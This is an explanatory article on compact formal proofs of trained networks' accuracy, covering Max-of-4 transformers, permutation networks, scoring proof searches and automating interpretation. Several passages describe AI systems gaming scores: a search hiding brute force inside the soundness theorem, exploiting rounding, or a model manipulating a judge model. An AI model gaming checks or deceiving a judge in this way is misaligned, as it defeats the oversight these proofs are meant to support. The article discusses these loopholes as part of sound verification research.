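# Using AI systems to search for compact proofs about other neural networks

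## What a compact proof about a neural network is

A compact proof is a mathematical proof that a particular trained neural network reaches a stated level of performance, such as an accuracy of at least 0.95. To count as compact, the proof must take far less computation to check than running the network on every possible input. This is possible when someone understands how the network arrives at its answers well enough to show that it must treat large groups of inputs alike, because a single argument can then cover each group. So far people have written these proofs by hand for a few small networks. The networks for which guarantees matter most are far too big for that, and researchers hope that AI systems could both work out how those networks operate and write the proofs.

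This line of work starts with a 2024 study by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported. The motive, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, was that someone who deeply understood a network's internals might be able to verify that it will not behave dangerously in situations nobody foresaw. The study itself covers a much simpler case. Its main networks take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest, a task called Max-of-4.

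### The network

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the answers come out right. Nobody picks the final values, and they come with no explanation. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on Max-of-4, differing only in the random seed. Each network was trained on 384,000 random examples, under 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs (64 × 64 × 64 × 64). On average, the trained networks get 99.92% of all inputs right.

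They are transformers, the design behind today's language models, cut down to a single layer and about 8,300 weights. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and the numbers 0 to 63 here. The network turns each token into a vector (here, a list of 32 numbers) and adds a second vector that marks its position. In the attention step, it compares the last token with the token at each of the four positions and computes an attention score for each. The softmax function turns the four scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Each token adds to 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, in proportion to its share. The last token also adds a little more by a direct route that bypasses attention. The answer is the number with the highest output score.

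Because there is only one layer, one can multiply the weight matrices together in advance and get tables that a person can look at:

- The attention table, 64 by 64, gives the attention score between each possible last token and each token it might attend to.
- The output table, also 64 by 64, gives what each token adds to the score of each answer when the network attends to it.
- The direct table gives what the last token adds by the direct route.
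- Two smaller tables give the effects of position on attention and on output.

A mechanistic interpretation is an account of the steps by which a network's weights turn an input into an output. The one for Max-of-4 is short. In the attention table, scores rise with the size of the token attended to and hardly depend on the last token, so most of the attention goes to the largest number. In the output table, nearly every row has its largest entry at the token itself, so the network copies whatever it attends to. Position and the direct route matter little. Gross gives an early example in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, slides from a February 2024 talk. On the input 40, 62, 3, 0, the network gives the answer 62 a score of 32.6, compared with 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63.

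The account is incomplete because copying fails for roughly the six smallest numbers. This makes almost no difference, since fewer than one input in 10,000 has all four numbers below 6.

Interpretations of real language models are rarely this complete. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest evidence for the approach in narrow, well-defined behaviours, such as attention heads continuing a repeated pattern.

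### What the theorem states

The theorem has the form

E[f(label, M(input))] ≥ b

M is the trained network, with its weights fixed. The label is the right answer, and f is 1 if the network's answer matches it and 0 if not. E is the average over all inputs, here 16,777,216 of them, weighted equally. So the left side is the network's true accuracy, and b is the bound, the accuracy that the proof guarantees. Tightness is how close b is to the true accuracy. For a network with accuracy 0.9992, a bound of 0.95 is fairly tight and a bound of 0.3 is loose.

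Running a network on a few thousand random inputs gives a good estimate of its accuracy but doesn't show what happens on the inputs that weren't sampled. A proof covers every input. It also applies to one specific network, whereas most statistical guarantees in machine learning apply to networks trained in a certain way. Earlier work on verifying specific networks mostly proved local facts, such as that a small change to an input doesn't change the answer, and relied on the network's architecture rather than on what the network had learned to do.

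In episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Daniel Filan objected that average accuracy is a strange thing to guarantee if the worry is a rare disaster. Gross replied that the proofs split the inputs into groups, bound the worst case in each group and then combine these bounds, weighting each group. The proof strategy stays the same if the group weights change or if no input is allowed to fail, but the bounds may get much worse.

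### The two parts of the proof

The proof for each of the 151 networks combines an argument shared by all of them with a part that depends on that network's weights.

The bound computation is a program, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The soundness theorem is a proof that this number never exceeds the true performance, whatever the weights:

C(M′) ≤ E[f(label, M′(input))] for every possible network M′ of this shape.

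We then run C on the network of interest, M, and keep the record of the run. If C returns b, the soundness theorem implies that E[f(label, M(input))] ≥ b, which completes the proof. For another network of the same shape, we run C again and use the same soundness theorem.

The interpretation guides the person who designs C by showing which inputs to group and which details to drop, but the theorem does not depend on the interpretation being correct. If someone misreads the network and designs C around a mechanism that is not there, C returns a low number, which is still a true bound but not a tight one.

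Proof length is the amount of computation needed to check the proof. The soundness theorem has a fixed size, however large the network, so nearly all the length lies in the record of running C. That is why Gross and colleagues measure length as the cost of running the bound computation, counted in arithmetic operations. (They allow any formal system in which checking time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. For systems where it does not, they count the steps of the check.)

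As Gross explained to Filan, a "compact" proof is one that is quick to check, even if it was hard to find. Its length does not include the effort of finding it, whether a person studied the network for months or a machine tried a million candidates. The study applies this rule even to small steps within a proof. For example, some of its bound computations use a standard way of splitting a matrix into its main directions, and the study counts the work of verifying the split but not of computing it.

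### Two proofs that need no understanding

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and counts the right answers, which takes only a few lines of code. Soundness is immediate because C is the accuracy itself, and for the same reason the bound is perfectly tight, averaging 0.9992 for Max-of-4. The proof takes on the order of v^(k+1)·k·d operations, where v is the number of possible tokens (64), k is the length of the sequence (4) and d is the length of the vectors (32). On a task this small, it runs in about a minute.

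Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the computation required by 64. Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof for Max-of-20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, too many for any computer to run. That is about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

At the other end is the vacuous bound. Accuracy is at least 0 by definition, and proving that takes no computation.

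When a proof checks inputs one at a time, the accuracy it can prove grows linearly with the number checked. Checking a tenth of all inputs, chosen from those the network gets right, proves an accuracy of at least 0.1, and checking half of them this way proves at least 0.5. This requires no understanding of how the network works, so a compact proof has to prove a higher accuracy with the same number of operations.

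### The cubic proof

The most instructive proof in the study is called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of tokens. It uses a single insight about the network, that the maximum is the one token that deserves attention (Topos Institute, *Compact Proofs*, slides from an October 2024 talk on the project). The proof looks up the attention scores rather than assuming that the network attends to the maximum.

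The network is right on an input when every wrong answer scores below the true maximum, meaning that the wrong answer's score minus the true maximum's score is negative. This difference is a sum of three pieces, which the proof handles one by one.

The proof takes the direct route's contribution from the direct table. The contribution from position is a weighted average over the four positions, which can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the proof uses the value for the worst position. This overestimates the contribution only slightly, because position has little effect here.

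The piece due to the tokens is also a weighted average. The same shortcut would ruin the bound, though, because the worst case would be all the attention going to a wrong token, and then no input passes. A finer argument is necessary. Write u for how strongly a token pushes towards the wrong answer w, a for the attention score that the token attracts and p for the attention score that its position attracts. The piece is then

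Σ u·e^(a+p) / Σ e^(a+p)

with both sums running over the four positions. Now suppose two of the positions hold different tokens x and y, neither of them the maximum nor the last token. Replace y by x, so that both positions hold x. Or replace x by y, so that both hold y. Some algebra shows that these two changes always push the total in opposite directions (or leave it alone). The mixed sequence therefore lies between the two purer ones, and one of the purer ones is at least as bad.

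Repeating this step until no mixed sequences remain shows that the worst case is always a "pure" sequence, one that contains the maximum, the last token and copies of at most one other token. For example, suppose the network is correct on 62, 40, 40 followed by 0, and on 62, 3, 3 followed by 0, in every order of the first three numbers. Then it must also be correct on 62, 40, 3 followed by 0, so there is no need to run it on that input.

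The check also doesn't need to run every order of the tokens. Gross and colleagues prove that, when positions are ranked by how much attention they attract, the worst order places equal tokens next to each other. The check therefore needs only two arrangements, one with the copies of the maximum in the positions that attract the most attention and one with them in the positions that attract the least.

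The remaining step is to count the inputs certified correct. Each case has a fixed maximum, last token and number c of smaller tokens in the first three places. For each smaller token, we run the check on the pure sequence with c copies of it. If n tokens pass, the model is right on every sequence built from them, and there are (3 choose c)·nᶜ such sequences. For example, suppose the maximum is 62, the last token is 0, c is 2, and 60 of the 62 smaller tokens pass. Then 62 checks certify 3 × 60² = 10,800 of the 11,532 inputs in that case. Adding up the certified inputs over all cases and dividing by 16,777,216 gives the bound.

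In the imaginary example, two tokens failed, so the proof counts none of the 732 sequences containing either of them as correct, although the network may well get most of them right. This kind of undercounting, together with the worst-case assumption about position, lowers the bound for Max-of-4 to about 0.95.

By Gross's count, the number of cases drops from 16,777,216 to 1,048,576 (64³ times 4). Each case takes little computation once the tables exist, and the total is on the order of v³k² operations. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 4 million operations for Max-of-4, compared with 137 billion from the brute-force formula.

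### Cheaper proofs with weaker bounds

A bound computation that runs in less than cubic time can't check every combination of maximum, last token and third token. It can only check pairs, which leaves around 65,000 cases. It has to assume the worst case for everything it no longer checks, and this is where the rest of the interpretation becomes useful.

Since attention increases with token size and hardly depends on the last token, the sub-cubic proofs group together all tokens that are at least a chosen gap below the maximum. They require the network to be correct even for the worst case in that group. If a sequence contains a token that is below the maximum by less than the gap, the proofs count that sequence as a failure.

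Compact proofs also have to bound sums without checking every combination of inputs. Suppose the quantity of interest is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and checking every triple (x, y, z) would take too much computation. Adding the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g gives a lower bound, but it can be far too low, because the two minima may need different values of y. For example, suppose f is 0 and g is 10 when y is 1, and f is 10 and g is 0 when y is 2. The sum is always 10, but the separate minima add up to 0. If g depends mainly on y, a better bound comes from averaging g over z, adding that average to f before minimising, and minimising the remainder of g separately. In the example, this recovers the full 10. Gross and colleagues call this method the "mean+diff trick".

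The proofs that reduce computation the most avoid multiplying out whole tables. The attention table is almost entirely one pattern, in which bigger tokens get more attention, so a proof can keep that pattern, which takes little compute, and bound the rest. A similar method works for the direct table. Varying where each trick is used gives 100 sub-cubic strategies, for a total of 102 with the cubic and brute-force proofs.

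For Max-of-4, the best sub-cubic bounds average a little over 0.8. Using the treatment of the attention table that takes the least compute lowers the average to 0.316, and treating the direct table the same way as well lowers it to 0.283. The tradeoff between compute and tightness is clearer on longer sequences, where Gross and colleagues reused the same strategies. The figures below are averages over the trained networks, and the brute-force accuracies are estimates from sampling.

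| Proof | Cost grows as | Max-of-5: bound | Max-of-5: operations | Max-of-20: bound | Max-of-20: operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 0.999 | 2⁵⁴ | 0.995 | 2¹⁴⁸ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 0.941 | 2²⁶ | 0.884 | 2²⁹ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 0.705 | 2²² | 0.561 | 2²⁴ |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 0.405 | 2²² | 0.486 | 2²⁴ |
| Main pattern only, attention table | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 0.682 | 2²² | 0.547 | 2²⁴ |
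| Main pattern only, both tables | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 0.628 | 2²² | 0.526 | 2²⁴ |
| Attention table never multiplied out | v²k² + vd + v²d | 0.354 | 2²¹ | 0.322 | 2²⁴ |

Increasing the input from five numbers to twenty multiplies the computation required for brute force by 2⁹⁴ and for the cubic proof by about eight. The cubic proof for Max-of-20 runs in under two minutes and still guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.884.

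The proofs in the lower rows give up half the bound and save almost no computation, because they all still include a v²d term. That term comes from multiplying out the output table in full. Gross and colleagues could see that the table copies, but not how its factors produce the copying, so they found no way to bound it with less computation. The bounds fall for a different reason, which is structureless noise. This noise consists of small leftover parts of the weights that probably do nothing, but a proof must assume the worst case for them.

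### Why automation was an aim from the start

Gross opened the February 2024 talk by asking what people would need, if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow, in order to trust an automatic pipeline that generates explanations of neural networks. The answer on the slide was formal proof.

The reasoning starts from how researchers graded interpretations at the time. They tested faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. By that standard, the best explanation of any network is a record of every step of its computation, even though this explains nothing. A human researcher would be embarrassed to submit such a record, but an optimiser rewarded for faithfulness might produce one, as might an AI system under pressure to score well. Penalising length discourages this, since a record of every step is the longest proof there is. Requiring the proof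 to be valid also rules out short, appealing explanations that are false.

Gross gave Filan the example of OpenAI using one GPT model to label the neurons of another. It was hard to tell how much to trust the labels or how much they helped. If the model had instead produced a proof about the other network's performance, anyone could have graded the proof by its length and the tightness of its bound, without needing to trust or even understand the system that found it.

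Gross also said that the project began with the aim of getting proofs for their own sake and became a way of measuring understanding, because proofs about neural networks are so hard to get. Such a measure is useful to an automatic search even if nobody ever proves anything about a large model, but an automatic search for proofs will face the same difficulty. The Topos Institute slides list both automatic interpretation and automatic formalisation as open problems. They point to Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof for formalisation, but leave the second step of their plan for interpretation unspecified.

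### What people do and what machines do today

In the Max-of-4 study, machines trained the networks and ran the bound computations, and a slow search program chose the gaps in the sub-cubic proofs. People interpreted the network, wrote the bound computations in PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks) and proved soundness with pen and paper. Gross told Filan that they searched for a proof by fixing a budget, say cubic in the number of tokens, then going through the network part by part and asking how much of its variation the budget could capture. This sounds like something a program could do, but nobody had written one.

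By June 2026 the division of labour had barely changed. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper co-written by Gross, identifies the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the key bottleneck. It offers a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a small auxiliary network that can be trained automatically, but so far the recipe gives only vacuous bounds for a whole network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes interpretability in general as largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement of experiments.

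Machines are taking over the writing and checking of proofs faster than any other part of the work. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (September 2026) includes Lean versions of its two central theorems, produced through an automatic formalisation workflow, and urges others to do the same for self-contained results about toy models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) also comes with Lean formalisations. The soundness theorem for Max-of-4 is a result of this kind, so it looks like a natural candidate for formalisation.

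*Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, a Manifund grant proposal for work between August and November 2026, would have several frontier models propose and prove theorems about attention, with Lean checking the results. Its first question is how many attention heads it takes to represent a given logical function, which concerns what transformers can compute in principle, not what one trained network has learned. People would still choose the questions. According to the proposal, the most likely failure is that the agents will need so much expert steering that they do no better than researchers working in the usual way.

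## What the search looks for and how a candidate proof is scored

To start an automatic search for compact proofs, people must supply the weights of a trained network, a distribution over its inputs, and a performance measure such as accuracy. The search must return a bound computation and a soundness theorem. If a program can check the theorem, it can score the pair without human judgement by checking the theorem, running the bound computation, and recording the bound and the proof length. The goal is the tightest bound for a given proof length.

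In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) state their theorem for any input distribution and any performance measure, but they only prove bounds on accuracy with all inputs equally likely. Extending the proofs to log-loss, which depends on the probability a network assigns to the right answer, would take little extra work, because they already compute how far each wrong answer's score falls below the right answer's. The paper measures tightness by dividing each bound by the network's true accuracy, so a bound of 0.9 is perfectly tight for a network that gets 90% of its inputs right.

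### The trade-off between length and tightness

Each candidate proof is a point on a graph with proof length on the horizontal axis and the bound on the vertical axis. The vacuous bound is in the bottom left corner and the brute-force proof is in the top right. Checking inputs one at a time gives proofs along the straight line between them, so a proof reflects understanding only if it lies above that line.

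For Max-of-4, Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every input by brute force takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and the cubic proof about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer. With 2²⁵ operations, checking inputs one at a time would prove an accuracy of about 0.0000002, while the cubic proof guarantees about 0.95.

With this many inputs, though, the line is easy to beat. One of the weakest sub-cubic proofs guarantees an accuracy of only 0.0000034, or about 57 of the 16,777,216 inputs. That guarantee is useless, but it is still more than 200 times what checking inputs one at a time would prove for the same computation. A harder test is to compare proofs with each other. A proof is worth keeping if no other proof is both shorter and at least as tight. The proofs that pass this test form a curve, the Pareto frontier, and a search makes progress when it pushes the curve up or to the left.

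The curve slopes because a shorter proof usually has to leave out more detail. Among the sub-cubic proofs that keep only the main pattern of the attention table, bounds tend to be tighter for networks whose table is closer to having only that pattern. In one family of proofs, this closeness accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness. But across all the proofs, those that use the most understanding have the weakest bounds, because they are also the shortest. A search that scored proofs only by their bounds would therefore always end up at brute force.

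To check whether shorter proofs rely on more understanding, Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers each proof has to look up because the interpretation does not supply them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ inputs, leaving 64⁵ (about a billion) numbers unexplained. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the network's five tables, about 2¹⁴ after rounding. Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained, although Gross and colleagues call the correlation only suggestive.

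A single score would be more convenient for a search program than two numbers. Filan suggested comparing the area between the straight line and the curve with the area above the curve. Gross answered that no proof could reach much of the area above the curve. For example, with only enough computation to run the network once, the best possible proof probably covers a single input. A fair score would compare each proof with the best possible proof of the same length, but nobody knows what that proof is.

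Another option is to subtract a penalty for complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, do this for explanations of neural networks in general. They prefer an explanation E that no small edit can improve on the score

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, and k(E) measures how complex it is. A search for proofs could use the tightness of the bound in place of the first term and proof length in place of the second. Someone would still have to decide how much tightness an extra operation is worth.

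Gross also gave Filan a target for length alone, which is roughly the number of weights plus the number of data points. A proof that only had to go through the weights once and the data once would be about that long, while brute force takes roughly the product of the two numbers. For a billion weights and a billion data points, the target is 2 billion steps instead of a billion billion. Gross thinks most existing interpretations are far from this target. An interpretation of part of a network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, does reach it.

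### How people searched

Gross started from a cubic budget, which for Max-of-4 allows a proof to loop over three quantities with 64 possible values each, or 262,144 combinations. Choosing the three takes skill, and the choice can differ from one part of the network to another. For one part, Gross might split the inputs by the last token, the maximum and the largest of the other tokens. For another, the wrong answer under consideration might replace the largest of the other tokens. The maximum is always one of the three, because an argument about one maximum does not carry over to the next. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 41 and 42 are neighbours.

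Under a quadratic budget, it is best to skip checking the combinations that matter least. For example, the direct route depends on the last token and the copying step depends on the maximum, so checking them together for every wrong answer would involve three quantities. A sub-cubic proof instead finds the direct route's worst case over all last tokens, then adds it to the figure for each maximum. This loses little tightness because the direct route has little effect on the answer whatever the last token is.

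Gross and colleagues produced 100 sub-cubic proofs by systematically varying an outline. The variations came from three separate choices, with 10, 5 and 2 options, so this was already a small grid search. A program can score every proof on every network, and in some comparisons Gross and colleagues kept whichever sub-cubic proof gave the best bound for each network.

A second search, inside the first, chose the table of gaps below the maximum that each sub-cubic proof requires. A gap of 1 covers every sequence but requires the network to be right even when a competing token is just below the maximum. A gap of 10 makes the test much easier to pass but leaves out all sequences containing a token 1 to 9 below the maximum. The soundness theorem holds for every possible table, so a bad choice weakens the bound but cannot make it false. Nobody therefore has to trust the program that chose the table,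 and the same would be true if a language model proposed it.

This search could not find new shortcuts. All 100 sub-cubic proofs recombine shortcuts that people had already invented for this network, and an automatic search on an unfamiliar network would have to find its own.

### Why a proof is harder to game than other scores

A search program will exploit any weakness in its score. Causal scrubbing, a test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, shows how this can happen. A researcher names the parts of a network that are supposed to produce some behaviour, and the test randomises the activity of all the other parts. If the behaviour persists, the other parts were irrelevant and the explanation passes.

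As Gross pointed out to Filan, the explanation "the whole network" always passes, because it leaves nothing to randomise. Penalising the number of parts does not solve the problem, because an explanation could have a single part that runs the whole network. Filan suggested measuring how many bits it takes to describe what each part does, as if compressing the description into a zip file. But if a network finds the maximum of its inputs perfectly, the shortest description is "it computes the maximum", which is true but doesn't explain how the network does it.

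Scoring by proof length handles all three cases. Running the whole network, in one part or many, is the brute-force proof, which is the longest. "It computes the maximum" is not a proof until someone shows that these particular weights do so, and that demonstration counts towards the length. A proof has to compress the full record of the network's computation on all inputs, and a short description of the network does not necessarily shorten that record, just as a program with a loop can be a few lines long and still take billions of steps to run.

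Proofs are also stricter about the parts that an explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing gives those parts random values, whereas a proof must assume the values that would do the most damage. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows, which requires describing the processes of growth and also showing that nothing in the body acts as a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses.

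This strictness makes compact proofs much harder to apply than causal scrubbing. Filan noted that researchers have learned unwelcome things about their own explanations from causal scrubbing. Gross also thinks highly of it, and expects that a version of compact proofs that allowed some uncertainty would look a lot like it.

### A test on networks that combine permutations

A useful score also has to favour better explanations over worse ones. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested the score on a case where researchers had disagreed. The networks take two permutations (reorderings) of five objects and output the single permutation that has the same effect as the two combined. There are 120 permutations, so 14,400 inputs are possible. Each network has one hidden layer, in which every neuron adds a number for the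 first permutation to a number for the second, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and uses the result to raise or lower the network's score for each possible answer.

Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron instead sorts the permutations into sets called cosets and treats all members of a coset alike. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. The numbers in the neurons come from a small set of points, which Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set (rho-set), and each permutation rearranges these points. In the simplest case, there are five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, with a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points.

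If a network followed this scheme exactly, the score of an answer would depend only on how it differs from the correct answer, and the correct answer would win by the same margin on every input. This makes a compact proof possible:

1. The bound computation takes the network's weights and a text that assigns each neuron to a ρ-set, and builds an idealised network that follows the scheme exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network once to find the margin by which the correct answer wins.
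3. For each input, it bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which this difference is smaller than the margin. The real network must be right on all of them.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and also wrote a bound computation for the coset explanation. The coset bound was 0% for every network. The ρ-set bound averaged 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds to compute, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. (Ignoring constant factors, the saving should be 120-fold. On a task this small, it was only threefold.)

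The ρ-set bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not follow the scheme. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others the neurons lacked a shared direction that the scheme requires. The bound averaged 91.7% on the 55 networks with neither fault. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the search for faults began with the networks that had scored badly. The split is better evidence, because the failed proofs revealed that half of the networks work differently. Checking for the properties that the two earlier explanations describe would not have shown this, since all 100 networks have them.

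Wu and colleagues also repeated the experiments that Stander's group had used to support the coset explanation, this time on a network where that explanation could not be correct, and the results still appeared to support it. Such experiments can refute an explanation, but passing them is weak evidence in its favour. In a proof, a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against it. The coset explanation does get some things right, and its 0% bound may be partly due to needlessly pessimistic assumptions in the proof. There is no formal procedure for turning an explanation into a proof, so a score of 0 in an automatic search does not show whether the interpretation is wrong or the proof is clumsy.

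Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same disagreement to argue that interpretability needs agreed criteria for choosing between explanations. They compare four methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. Jaburi is also an author of the ρ-set study, so this assessment is not entirely independent.

### Ways to game the score that remain

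The computation spent finding a proof does not count towards its length, so a proof can include any amount of data prepared in advance. The text that assigns neurons to ρ-sets is a small example. A larger one is Gross's plan for language models, in which the proof includes a re-encoded copy of the whole dataset. Producing that copy requires running the network on every data point, which already takes as much computation as brute force. Gross suggested to Filan that sampling could reduce this computation, but the result would then hold only with high probability.

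Prepared data can't produce a false bound, because the bound computation has to check whatever data it uses. The text supplied with a ρ-set proof could claim that the network's accuracy is 100%, but as Wu and colleagues point out, a computation that accepted this claim without checking it would have no valid soundness theorem. The checking counts towards the proof's length. The main limitation is that a compact proof may not have saved any computation. If the network is small enough to run on every input, the proof is useful for what it reveals about the explanation. If the network is too large for that, the search can't rely on brute force either.

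Gross and colleagues don't count the soundness theorem when measuring a proof's length, and an automatic search could exploit this. It could write a bound computation that checks for one particular network and returns 0.9992, then hide a full brute-force calculation inside the soundness theorem. The proof would be valid, but its measured length would be almost zero. Including the computation needed to check the soundness theorem in the length would fix this.

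The soundness theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round their results. A proof that accounts for this would need two further bounds, one on the rounding error in the bound computation and one on the rounding error in the network itself. Gross and colleagues expect existing methods to be able to provide them but leave this to future work. The errors are probably negligible in an ordinary network, but a search that could also modify the network might find cases where they are not.

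The input distribution is easier to exploit, because a network can score well on a distribution that leaves out the inputs that matter. Gross and colleagues recommend choosing one broad enough to include anything the network might encounter. Changing the weights of the groups of inputs later does not require a new proof, but the new bound may be poor if most of the weight falls on groups where the proof used little computation. The bound may also be poor because the network itself performs badly on the heavily weighted inputs. For example, no proof could guarantee high accuracy if the very small numbers that Max-of-4 networks fail to copy were the norm.

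### Proving a weak statement about safety

The search looks for proofs of a given theorem, so if the theorem specifies the wrong property, even a perfect score is of little use. The right answer is easy to define for Max-of-4, but nobody has a formal definition of safe behaviour for a large language model. When Filan raised this problem, Gross replied that it matters less than one might think, provided the proof is very short.

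Gross's example uses a deliberately weak stand-in for safety, which is that a second AI model judges the first model's output to be safe. A very short proof that the first model always passes this check would have to identify the parts of that model that determine the verdict. Gross hopes these would be largely the same parts that determine whether the output really is safe. The argument relies on the general idea from machine learning that a short explanation of what has been observed tends to hold for new cases too.

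The first of Filan's two objections was that a model might behave well on all the data people think to include, but do something catastrophic on a rare input that is hard to find. Gross proposed enlarging the distribution until it is bound to include such inputs, for example to all token sequences up to a certain length. The theorem would then be that, on any such sequence, the second model does not classify the output as, say, instructions for making a bomb.

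The theorem has to rule out any failure, because almost all random sequences of tokens are gibberish and a model could fail on every meaningful request while still having a near-perfect average. Ruling out every failure requires worst-case reasoning, which is what weakens the bounds.

Filan's second objection was that an output can look good to a judge without being good. Gross replied that a short proof would show why the outputs look good, so people could see whether they are good or the model has found some way to manipulate the judge. Gross argued that outputs look good without being good mainly when something has put a lot of effort into making them look good. Filan pointed out that a highly capable AI system puts a lot of effort into everything it does. Gross answered that a short proof about such a system would require a general understanding of how optimisation works, far beyond what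 anyone has today.

In this theorem, a second model, the judge, measures the first model's performance, so the proof has to cover the weights of both. If the judge approves nearly everything, there may be a very short proof that all outputs pass, but we would learn nothing from it about the model that produced them. A short proof of a weak statement is therefore informative only if the judge would have rejected many of the outputs that a different model might have produced.

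Gross defended weak theorems with an example from ordinary software. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An attacker who could run arbitrary code on the computer could also make it print, so this trivial-sounding proof rules out all such attacks. A proof that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule them out.

The example also suggests that such a proof would be hard to find, since it would have to rule out every attack of this kind. Filan said that a compact proof of almost anything about a large model now seemed so powerful that it was hard to believe anyone would find one. Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

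## Producing the interpretation by machine

An automatic pipeline for compact proofs would start by turning a network's weights and data into an interpretation. People did this by hand for Max-of-4 and for the networks that combine permutations. Software can now produce several kinds of interpretation, but researchers designed it mostly to help people understand networks, and an interpretation can do that without being precise enough to support a proof.

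### What a proof needs from an interpretation

A bound computation can use an interpretation that supplies three things:

- **Cases:** a way to sort inputs into groups that the network treats alike.
- **A stand-in:** a calculation that predicts the network's behaviour across a whole case, with much less computation than running the network on every input in it.
- **An error bound:** a limit on how far the real network can depart from the stand-in, again without running it on every input.

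In the cubic proof for Max-of-4, each case is a combination of the maximum, the last token and the number of smaller tokens. The stand-in is the check on pure sequences, and the error bound comes from the argument about mixed sequences and the worst-case allowance for position.

The proof about permutations uses an idealised network as the stand-in. Gross told Filan that working out the idealised network's margin takes very little computation. Nearly all of the proof's length goes into bounding the gap between the idealised network and the real one, which takes about as much computation as running the network several times.

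Bounding the gap is tedious, but the same techniques worked for Max-of-4, permutations and modular addition. Gross expects them to work for almost any network that relies on matrix multiplication. If that is right, a machine could reuse much of the error bound from one network to the next, and would mainly need to find the cases and the stand-in for each new network.

### Labels and features

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT to label neurons. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of method as one in which people choose the experiments and a language model looks for a pattern in the text that activates a neuron. A label such as "words about the weather" suggests a case for a proof, but it doesn't specify how active the neuron will be on a given word or what later layers do with that activity. It therefore doesn't provide a stand-in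 whose error the proof could bound.

Sparse autoencoders produce numbers as well as labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features, each of which is a direction in that activity. In the notation of Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, the layer's activity h is approximated by

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

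where b is a constant, each d is the direction of a feature and each z is how active that feature is. Most of the z values are zero for any given word. The active features define cases, the sum is a stand-in for the layer's activity, and anyone can measure the gap between h and ĥ.

The trouble is that all of this concerns a single layer. Gross pointed out to Filan that such features show how to split up the data at that layer, but not how the network arrived at them or what it does with them afterwards. A proof would still have to run the other layers in full. (Crosscoders, which share one set of features across many layers, are a response to this problem.)

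Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that independently trained sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same network. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what the network represents, but it matters less for a proof, since a search can keep whichever features give the tightest bound.

### Circuit graphs

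A circuit is a set of network parts that together produce some behaviour. A standard example of such a behaviour is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, researchers traced this behaviour to a few attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step. To find a circuit, a program disables or replaces parts one by one and checks whether the behaviour persists. The program then outputs a graph of the parts that matter and the connections between them.

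Gross objects that such graphs often show which parts connect but not what they compute. For Max-of-4, the graph would have arrows from the four tokens to the attention step, from there to the output, and from the last token straight to the output. This graph is correct, but it would also fit a network that returns the smallest number. It leaves out the pattern in the attention table and the copying, so nobody can use it to predict an answer, and it can't serve as a stand-in for the network.

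Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, acknowledge this limitation in their own graphs, which record how strongly each part of the network influences later parts on a given input. Nobody can calculate the network's output from such a graph alone. The recorded strengths can also mislead. If an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes hardly affect it, so a measure based on small changes underestimates the effect of removing that token's contribution altogether.

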